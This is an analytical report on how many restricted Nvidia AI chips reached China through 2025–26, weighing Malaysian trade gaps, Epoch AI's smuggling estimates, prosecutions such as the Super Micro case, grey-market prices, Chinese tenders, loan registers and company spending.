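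Published figures for March differ, though exports rose enormously under either one. TrendForce gives $2.40 billion rather than $1.87 billion. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* puts January at $1.12 billion, which leaves about $2.59 billion for February and March combined. The higher March figure would put February at only about $190 million, which seems too low after such a strong January. The lower figure would put February at about $720 million and looks more likely to be comparable with the rest of the series.

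The surge might have meant that Malaysia was filling its own new data centres, or that it was passing the servers on to China. There was good evidence of local demand. Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations* mentions more than $25 billion of data-centre investment by companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation that would have limited chip sales to most countries, was due to take effect in May 2025. The US government dropped the rule shortly before then.

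Later data suggest that both readings were partly right, but that onward shipment to China accounted for the smaller part of the surge. Taiwan exported about $11.3 billion of computers to Malaysia between January 2024 and April 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 combined. Even if all of those servers came from Taiwan, they would equal about a third of the $11.3 billion, and a smaller share of Taiwan's exports to Malaysia over the full two years. More could have reached China under other customs codes or countries of origin, but moving most of the surge that way would have required a great deal of false or unusual paperwork.

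Chinese developers may still have used chips that stayed in Malaysia. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew there in the same month as Taiwan's $1.87 billion of exports, carrying hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. Servers used this way don't add to the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records. The surge was therefore a more useful signal of what Chinese developers could train than it seemed from the debate over smuggling.

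### Malaysian and Singaporean controls

In February 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, rejected allegations of chip smuggling and pointed to the country's Strategic Trade Act. WorldECR's *Malaysia denies chip smuggling claims, reaffirms export control commitments* (2025) notes that the law already covered transit and transshipment as well as exports. A month later Zafrul said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship". He had set up a task force with the digital minister (Fortune, 2025).

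Singapore had arrested nine people by that March, and it charged three of them over the Dell and Super Micro servers. Fidelity puts the alleged fraud at $390 million. A prosecution like this can deter other resellers, but it doesn't make the trade figures easier to interpret.

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia introduced permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips. Anyone planning to export or ship them must tell the government at least 30 days beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). They must also report any reasonable suspicion that someone will misuse the chips. The rules give Malaysian officials advance notice of honest shipments, but they also give smugglers a stronger reason to use a false description, which makes the published statistics less trustworthy from that date. A fall in Malaysia's recorded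 server exports after July 2025 could reflect either less trade or a change in labelling.

Both shipments seized in 2026 had false labels. The 72 servers found in June were labelled "computer components", and the 30 found in October were labelled electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the October shipment had come from one Asian country and was about to leave for another without a permit. Officials linked it to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. They said the syndicate named Malaysia as a stop to avoid restrictions on the way to the next destination.

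The two seizures were worth about $25 million together, while the 2024–25 gap averages about $130 million a month. If the suspected trade had continued at that rate, the seizures would have stopped less than a week's worth of it.

The United States then required licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil under its rule of November 2026, according to *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, an analysis by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. On 19 November a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Malaysian authorities would review whether chips routed through the country had gone elsewhere and whether those shipments complied with Malaysian law. The customs department will help, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). If the government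 publishes its findings, they could settle how much of the $3.2 billion was legitimate.

### The AI Chip Imports explorer

Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz at Epoch AI have used customs records to estimate how much AI compute each country has received. They launched their open database, the AI Chip Imports explorer, on 27 October 2026. It relies on a bottleneck in the supply chain. As 何 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, a step that joins the silicon to its memory and connections. Taiwan's exports are therefore a natural place to start counting.

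Adding up imports can count some chips twice and miss others. A chip might fly from Taiwan to Mexico, go into a server there and continue by truck to Texas, in which case both Mexico and the United States would record it as an import. The total would also leave out chips that China both makes and uses, since they never cross a border as finished products. Epoch AI therefore combines customs data from around the world with data on domestic production.

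Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is widening, with the American share at 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, however. The difference between its shares of compute and chips has been attributed to export controls and to China's reliance on less powerful chips. The 10% and 18% shares imply that the average chip in China is only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

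These shares are a good guide to the overall balance but an imprecise way to detect an influx. If China's roughly two million H100e at the end of 2025 made up about a tenth of the world total, one percentage point is about 200,000 H100e. The entire Malaysian gap, converted to H100s, could be too small to change the rounded share. China's share could also stay flat during a large influx because the rest of the world is buying so quickly.

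The explorer also counts chips by physical location, so a server in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company doesn't count towards China. A server smuggled into China may not count either. If it is shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia under the correct customs code and then declared as "electric components" when it leaves Malaysia, an estimate based on customs codes will probably still place it in Malaysia.

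### Records of individual shipments

For some countries, researchers can get individual customs declarations, often from companies that collect and sell them. A declaration can name the sender and recipient and describe the goods in words. That description may include the chip model, which an HS code does not specify.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one AI server.

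This is far better evidence of diversion than the Malaysian gap, because it concerns particular goods with a name on the paperwork. But the amount would buy at most about 475 H100s and equals only 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap. The single shipment that Malaysian officers stopped in October 2026 was worth nearly as much as all 50 combined.

The main reason is probably that C4ADS counted only chips that the available records explicitly mention. It would have missed the servers in both Malaysian seizures, whose labels didn't mention Nvidia or AI. The 50 shipments are a sample of people who were careless or saw no need to hide, and there is no sound way to scale them up. C4ADS thinks its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume". The records are more useful for finding companies to investigate than for estimating volume. C4ADS also looked into the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singaporean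 company with $4.6 billion of reported imports of Nvidia hardware.

Even a declaration that names the chip may not reveal the final user. WireScreen found several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one says it got the chips from Malaysia. Some of the servers that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong may therefore have ended up in Russia.

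## Smuggling cases and the size of the undetected flow

Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered far more smuggled chips than appear in customs declarations, but their cases cover only part of the trade. To estimate the total from these cases, an analyst has to judge how many of the chips in each case reached China and how much smuggling went undetected.

Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate of smuggled AI compute in April 2026. It combined one estimate based on chips that went missing outside China with another based on the trade in smuggled chips inside China. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would be a modest supplement to China's legal purchases and domestic production at the low end of that range, but would make up most of the country's AI compute at the high end.

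### The known cases

Epoch AI lists twelve diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, ranging from a student with six A100s to a scheme involving about 80,000 chips. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of that.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. They did not charge Super Micro itself. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million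 of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many chips were involved. The $510 million is only a fifth of the $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did.

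The figure of 80,000 chips may also be a little high. At the prices You et al. assume, 40,000 B200s and 40,000 H200s alone would cost about $2.6 billion, but the $2.5 billion covered complete servers.

Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers to fool inspectors, after the real ones had left for China. If so, inspectors can't confirm that the real servers are still in a warehouse by counting alone.

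The Megaspeed figure is based on an inspection. Megaspeed, a cloud company founded by Alice Huang, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). An earlier Bloomberg investigation found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as missing and thinks most were Blackwells, so it counts them as about 111,000 H100e. They could be in China, but they could also have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. The model therefore allows for the possibility that none, some or all of them reached China.

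The entry for a company called Hao Global is only 1,776 H100s, the number believed, based on a plea deal, to have reached China. The 282,000 total combines figures of very different quality, and the largest are among the least certain.

### Scaling up with a detection rate

The next step is to divide the detected amount by the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that ever appears in a public case or report. Epoch AI puts the median rate at about 25% and gives the 90% range as 10–80% in one place and 10–60% in another. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate used.

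| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 listed H100e reached China | Total after discounting doubtful cases to 153,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The figure of 153,000 H100e comes from a rough reconstruction of the model's discounts. Using the middle of each range leaves three quarters of the Super Micro chips (106,000 H100e) and half of the Megaspeed chips (56,000). The other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000.

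This is why the published median for the diversion side, 530,000 H100e, is less than half of the 1.1 million that simple division gives. The reconstruction gives a higher figure, 610,000, presumably because the full simulation uses whole distributions rather than midpoints. But its extremes of 190,000 and 1.5 million are close to the published interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone could account for nearly all of the uncertainty on the diversion side.

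Nobody has measured the share of chip smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI draws on research into other crimes, which suggests detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier sales. That seems right, but it only supports a rate in the tens of per cent, which could mean 15% or 50%, a more than threefold difference.

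A single detection rate is also a simplification, because big schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. If the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases were the only large schemes, and only a tenth of the smaller ones have been detected, the discounted total would be about 370,000 H100e rather than 610,000. But one undiscovered scheme the size of Super Micro's would add more than 100,000. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in just six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Department of Justice (2026), so one case more or less can change the estimate a lot.

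The detection rate for any given year also rises as time passes. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the government did not publish a timeline of the case until November 2026. Recent years will therefore tend to show less smuggling than actually took place. Sellers' public statements don't make up for this delay. Nvidia has claimed that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Yet it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators had asked for its sales records.

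### Counting sellers inside China

Dealers in smuggled chips also have to advertise to find buyers, and some talk to journalists because selling restricted chips is legal in China. This lets analysts estimate smuggling by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, without guessing how much of it investigators have caught.

The method comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In mid-2024, the Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors and directly contacted 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number could easily be half or double the Journal's count, and used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that each distributor sold 17 to 1,000 chips per month.

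The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer a year, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. The total could be as low as about 8,000 if both inputs are at the bottom of their ranges, or as high as 1.8 million if both are at the top.

Sales per dealer are the weakest part of this calculation. News reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year per dealer, but they also described single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The estimate may be too high because journalists are more likely to write about large deals, or too low because the most professional smugglers probably avoid journalists.

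Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted servers and cards. The sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Some of those listings were probably fake, and several dealers may have been advertising the same supplier's chips. Similarly, the main calculation counts a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another.

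Epoch AI reused these ranges for 2024 and widened the range for the number of dealers to 20–200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It also allowed for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking H20 sales. The Financial Times had found that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

Epoch AI assumed that dealers' sales move together only partly, modeling a shock to the whole market plus separate variation for each dealer. The range of possible totals would be unrealistically wide if all dealers had good and bad years at the same time, and too narrow if their sales were unrelated, because high and low sellers would cancel out. Epoch AI then added roughly a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The resale-side estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

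### Combining the estimates

The diversion estimate gets more weight in the final figure because it is based on cases with specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate of 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000. This is because each run of the simulation averages a draw from each estimate's distribution. Both distributions have a long tail of very large values, and one such draw pulls the average up.

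If each run picked one of the two estimates at random instead, the median would be about 600,000 and the interval roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. Averaging narrows the interval because an extreme draw from one estimate is usually paired with an ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is reasonable only if the two estimates have unrelated errors. They share some evidence, so the published interval is probably too narrow. Three of the larger dealers and brokers appear in both lists, and some of the servers on sale in China in 2025 may well have come from the Super Micro scheme.

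Epoch AI is also more confident about the minimum than its model justifies. Epoch AI thinks the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000 H100e, because much smuggling goes undetected. But if only about 150,000 of the listed H100e reached China, undetected smuggling would have to add about another 150,000 for the total to reach 300,000.

Other published estimates are similar. For 2024 alone, Grunewald and Fist give a median estimate of about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval of about 20,000 to 800,000, and Epoch AI estimates 169,000. The two estimates differ more in computing power, at 103,000 and 159,000 H100e, because Grunewald and Fist assume that more of the chips were older A100s. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100e through 2025.

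The agreement among these three estimates is less reassuring because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI took most of the inputs for the resale part of its estimate from the same CNAS paper. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

CNAS's estimate may have been too low. Grunewald and Fist also considered a route in which smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40–99% of them on to China. They gave this only a 20% chance of being a major route in 2024, because nearly all of the reporting until then was about small dealers. The two largest cases since then both involve alleged bulk purchases by a company in Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist also expected front companies to keep some of their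 chips to look genuine, but replica servers would be a much cheaper way to do that.

None of these models can reveal a sudden influx, because the timing within each year is largely assumed. For 2024, Epoch AI spread its annual total over the quarters in line with H100 production one quarter earlier, so its estimate of smuggling rises smoothly from 18% of the year's total in the first quarter to 33% in the last. The Super Micro indictment is more useful because it gives dates for a specific burst of shipments. The $510 million of servers went to China in about three weeks, just after Washington restricted the H20, and the public learned of this ten months later. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the whole scheme, they held about 29,000 H100e.

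### What the November 2026 report would add

In November 2026 The Information reported a much larger number for the companies around Megaspeed, in an investigation of a network centred on the firm Shanghai Century Litong. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, Alice Huang allegedly helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, worth more than $7.5 billion. That is about $31,000 per chip, a plausible price, and the total would be about 240,000 H100e.

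If all of them reached China by the end of 2025, the detected total rises from 282,000 H100e to either about 411,000 or about 522,000. The lower total applies if the new figure includes the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites and therefore replaces that entry. The higher total applies if the two figures cover different chips. The chip types suggest that the overlap is small, since the missing chips were mainly Blackwells.

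Megaspeed's known imports can't account for 240,000 chips, because it had imported only about 136,000 by November 2025 and Nvidia found most of those. The bulk of the 240,000 must have come through other companies or in shipments that Bloomberg did not find. Some could already be on the list under another name, although Epoch AI thinks Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case are different companies.

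The 25% detection rate can't be applied to the new totals, because it was a guess about the share of smuggled chips that had come to light by April 2026. The model's estimate of undetected chips already includes any that surface later. If the true total is still 660,000 H100e, the detection rate has risen to between 62% and 79%. Dividing the new totals by 25% would wrongly give 1.6 to 2.1 million H100e, which is at or above the top of the published interval.

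The estimate should probably still go up, because a discovery this large is more likely if a lot of smuggling was happening. We can get a rough figure by treating the chips in the report like the missing Megaspeed chips in the model, where anywhere from none to all of them arrived. If the new chips replace the old entry and the detection rate stays the same, the 610,000 in the table rises to about 820,000. A higher detection rate would bring it back down.

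A discount this large is reasonable, partly because some of the chips may have arrived in 2026, after the period the estimate covers. The $7.5 billion is also more than twice the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records, so most of the chips must have travelled by other routes or under other descriptions.

Megaspeed's own records are also inconclusive. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of controlled Nvidia hardware, but the documents do not show any hardware reaching China (AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars).

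The $13.3 billion is also hard to convert into chips. The records include deposits, loans and amendments to earlier agreements, so the same equipment may appear more than once. One order was for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion, or about $3.5 million each. That is far more than an ordinary eight-chip server sells for, so each system presumably held many more chips. Two of the largest deals were part of an agreement to supply rented compute to Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, so they may not have involved smuggling.

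The United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on 23 November, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. The article found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed, although the Department of Justice has an open investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips. The best evidence that at least some restricted chips reached China is Bloomberg's report that two Chinese firms installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang.

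### Grey-market prices

Investigations take years, but dealers in China quote new prices all the time. One source told Reuters, in the report AsiaOne carried, that by the end of October 2026 dealers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

The higher price probably means that chips had become scarcer relative to demand. A year earlier, the H200 server would have cost about $300,000, not much more than a legal buyer elsewhere might pay. The market seems to have been well supplied in 2024 too. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than legal ones in the United States and usually arrived within weeks.

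It is much harder to work out how many chips are getting through. Chinese companies' demand for compute has been growing quickly, so the price of servers could have tripled even if smugglers were delivering as many chips as before, or more. The tripled price would mean that buyers got a third as many servers only if their total spending had stayed the same. A high price also makes smuggling more profitable, so it may lead to more attempts.

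A sudden fall in price would be a more useful signal of an influx. About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, so dealers would probably cut prices as soon as they heard that Beijing was letting the chips in, weeks or months before the chips showed up in trade statistics. False alarms are likely, though. According to Epoch AI, demand for grey-market chips seemed to drop when Washington lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, even though hardly any H20s followed.

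Comparing prices across chips would help rule out some false alarms. If H200 prices fell while Blackwell prices held steady, an increase in the supply of H200s would be a likelier explanation than a general fall in demand for Nvidia chips. An analyst would need quotes from many dealers to see this reliably, but the October prices came from one person.

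## Chinese tenders, company filings and spending plans

Chinese universities publish the prices they pay for restricted Nvidia chips because procurement law requires it. Lenders, listed companies and government statisticians in China also produce documents that mention AI hardware, for reasons unrelated to export controls. These documents cover chips that are already in the country or that someone there plans to buy.

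### Public tenders

When a Chinese public body buys something with government money, it generally has to announce the result. The Ministry of Finance circular *财政部关于做好政府采购信息公开工作的通知* (2015) requires the buyer to post a notice within two working days of choosing a supplier. The notice gives the supplier's name, the total price, and the model, quantity and unit price of the main goods. The buyer must also publish the contract. It can withhold state secrets and trade secrets, but the ministry ruled that a product's model and unit price don't count as trade secrets.

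Searching these notices for "H100" will still miss some purchases. The *Implementing Regulations of the Government Procurement Law* (2015) treat naming a brand as unfair to other suppliers, so a buyer may describe the chip without mentioning Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese military records identified chips only by their specifications.

For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS searched contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11,942,350 yuan ($1.7 million). Buyers often included the chips in large orders with many other products. One institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform" from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

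In November 2026, reporters found more recent purchases. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) draws on 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. It reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, on the US trade blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s for its management school in October. CNN counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

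The table gives the prices for purchases in Baptista's article that consisted only of chips.

| Buyer | Chips | Yuan per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 86,000 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100s | 80,800 |

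These prices come from awarded contracts, so they are a useful check on dealers' asking prices in the grey market. Eight H200s at the university's price would cost 3.5 million yuan, while dealers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server that month. The server's other parts probably explain only some of the difference. The chips may also differ, because the university bought a version of the H200 that plugs into an ordinary server, while large AI servers normally use a version with faster links between chips.

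How much a procurement record proves depends on the stage it comes from. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records involving 374 companies. According to Tom's Hardware, about 500 of the cases involved military units trying to get Nvidia hardware. Such requests are evidence only of demand. One of C4ADS's examples, a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, had no winner yet.

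An award is much better evidence, since Chinese agencies must verify that a supplier can fulfil the order before they announce the award. It still doesn't confirm delivery, as EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out about the two H200s. Buyers must issue a certificate when they accept goods, but the regulations require them to publish the outcome only for services provided to the public. Any one order could therefore have fallen through, but it is very unlikely that they all did, because awards keep appearing in many cities and the same buyers place further orders.

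Tenders provide much less information about when or how the chips arrived. When similar records emerged in 2024, an expert told IT Brew (2024) that the chips might have entered China before the ban, or that resellers might have evaded it afterwards. Entry before the ban is plausible for an A100 or an A800, but not for an H100, which Nvidia could never lawfully sell there. WireScreen found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for both A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026, and the H100 contracts are the stronger evidence of smuggling.

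Tenders are close to useless for estimating volume. Even if all 56 chips in C4ADS's count were H100s, Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 would be almost 12,000 times as large. The main reason is that the procurement rules cover public money, so an internet company can buy 10,000 H200s without posting the notice that a management school has to post for two.

Hidden chips also make the count too low. Costello found that records frequently disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers. Other counts based on tenders could be too high. The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies listed as Nvidia partners had won bids to supply blacklisted organisations, but the records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products.

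Rental contracts can also lead to double counting. In January, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan per contract. If the servers ran around the clock, the price was about 11 yuan per chip per hour, close to the 10 yuan another supplier listed for H800s. After seven months, the owner can rent the same chips to another university, and they will appear in a second notice.

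An increase in the number of chips found would not be a reliable sign of an influx either, because the count depends on how hard people look. C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 documents to identify 12 state-affiliated buyers. Universities named in the news may also start to describe their purchases more vaguely. Prices are harder to disguise. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, universities would probably pay less for them soon afterwards, and the notices would show the lower prices within days of each award.

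### Servers used to secure loans

Companies that lease servers or borrow against them leave records of much larger quantities. A company that can't or doesn't want to pay for servers upfront can lease them from a financing firm, or it can borrow against servers it already has. The parties then enter the deal in a public register so that other creditors know the lender has a claim on the equipment.

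China has had a single national register for most of these deals since January 2021. Under the State Council's *国务院关于实施动产和权利担保统一登记的决定* (2020), the parties file their own entries with the central bank's credit reference centre and are responsible for their accuracy. The centre does not check the substance of the entries. Individuals can sign up online to search the register, according to the *Brochure on the Unified Registration of Movables Financing for “Getting Credit”* (2020).

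Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) examined dozens of these entries and found up to 764 AI servers and computing modules worth $270 million, plus $31 million of networking equipment. The companies that raised the money are linked to relatives and associates of Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed.

Century Litong, a company that rents out computing power, leased most of the servers in five deals from May to December 2024. The deals covered as many as 512 servers, valued in the filings at 1.42 billion yuan, or about $200 million. Four of the deals placed equipment at a large data centre in Shanghai. i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026) reports that the other 252 items are modules that a related company pledged to Ping An Bank for a $70 million loan in April 2026.

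Reuters stresses that the records don't establish whether the servers contained banned chips, but one entry strongly suggests chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. It describes 128 servers with 1,024 graphics processors and total computing power of "989 PFLOPs" (989,000 trillion operations per second), or about 966 trillion per chip. The H100's published 16-bit speed is 989 trillion, so whoever wrote the entry probably took the figure from Nvidia's specifications and either rounded the number of chips to 1,000 or mixed up the units. An A100 reaches about a third of that speed and an H20 about 15%.

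The H100, H200 and H800 all have the same 16-bit speed, and H800s could have arrived legally until October 2023. The financing came at least seven months later, but a company can sell equipment it already owns to a leasing firm and lease it back. The register gives the date of the deal, not of the purchase or import.

Matching Chinese records with records from outside China can fill in some of the missing history. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report about H800 servers bought by Aperia Cloud Services, a Singaporean partner of Nvidia. Chinese government filings later linked the servers to a company in Shanghai, but Bloomberg did not say how that company had acquired them.

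If all 764 servers and modules held eight chips of the H100's speed, they would equal about 6,100 H100e. This is roughly 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, and far more than anyone has found in tenders. The real number could be lower, because the same equipment can secure more than one deal. i24NEWS cautions that the dollar figures are the value of financed assets, not necessarily of separate purchases. Reuters describes one deal for 128 servers at up to $450,000 each and another for 128 servers worth $57 million. At the maximum price, the first deal comes to nearly the same total as the second, so the two could conceivably cover the same servers.

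The number could also be higher. An inventory for the Shanghai site lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 network cards. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server uses ten cards of this type, so 10,000 cards would equip about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips. Some cards may be spares or belong to other machines. But networking equipment attracts less attention than AI chips, so borrowers may be more willing to describe it precisely.

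Borrowers don't have to finance their servers this way, so nobody can scale the register up to a national total. The register could give earlier warning than it has so far. The Century Litong deals date from 2024, but Reuters published them in November 2026. Much of that delay was presumably because nobody had looked, since anyone who searched for the right company could see the entries.

### Capital spending

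The companies that buy the most chips rarely appear in tenders, but their total spending is easier to see. Alibaba and Tencent, both listed companies, report capital expenditure every quarter. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

Tencent's capital expenditure shows how chip supply can drive spending. It fell from 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to 13.0 billion in the third. In November 2025, executives said the total for the year would be below their earlier guidance because of AI chip availability. The United States had restricted the H20 in April, so the fall fits the collapse in Nvidia's sales in China. When a company wants more chips than it can get, a sudden rise in its spending is a reasonable sign that supply has improved.

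ByteDance is private and doesn't publish comparable accounts. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, including about 85 billion yuan ($12 billion) on AI processors. A chip share of just over half is plausible, because the company also has to pay for buildings, power, networking and other equipment.

If ByteDance spent the whole $12 billion on H200s at $22,000 each, it would get about 545,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the total that Epoch AI's figures imply for China at the end of 2025. The table shows the results under less generous assumptions. Its Huawei figures use an illustrative price of $16,000 per chip and a third of the H100's speed.

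| How ByteDance spends the money | H100e in China |
|---|---|
| $12 billion on H200s for sites in China | 545,000 |
| Half of the chip budget goes to Huawei chips | 400,000 |
| Buildings and other equipment leave only 40% of total spending for chips | 410,000 |
| A third of the chips go to foreign sites | 360,000 |
| All three changes together | 200,000 |

None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they reduce the estimate by more than 60%. ByteDance's engineers could still use the chips at foreign sites. If the company rents chips there instead of buying them, much of the cost may count as operating expenses, so its access to compute could grow while its capital spending stays flat.

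A spending plan is also much weaker evidence than money already spent. A delivery of 10,000 H200s, the size Reuters reported for several large Chinese internet companies, costs $220 million at $22,000 per chip, or about 2% of ByteDance's planned chip budget. If ByteDance was one of those companies, it must have spent the rest on other chips, spent it at foreign sites, or not spent it. An analyst who had converted the plan into H200s would have predicted an inflow of chips that Beijing was holding up in Hong Kong.

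### Official totals of computing power

The Chinese government publishes totals of the country's computing power. Press reports in April 2026 put the national total at 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion operations per second. This figure is hard to interpret because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with.

| If the total is in | H100's speed (trillion operations per second) | Number of H100s with the same total |
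|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1,979 | 950,000 |
| 16-bit operations | 989 | 1.9 million |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations | 67 | 28 million |

If officials use 16-bit operations, the official total is close to the two million H100e that Epoch AI's estimates imply. This doesn't confirm the estimates, because the two figures may cover different hardware. H100e estimates cover specific AI chips, while a national total can include older graphics processors and scientific supercomputers that contribute little to training AI models. The national total also leaves out chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

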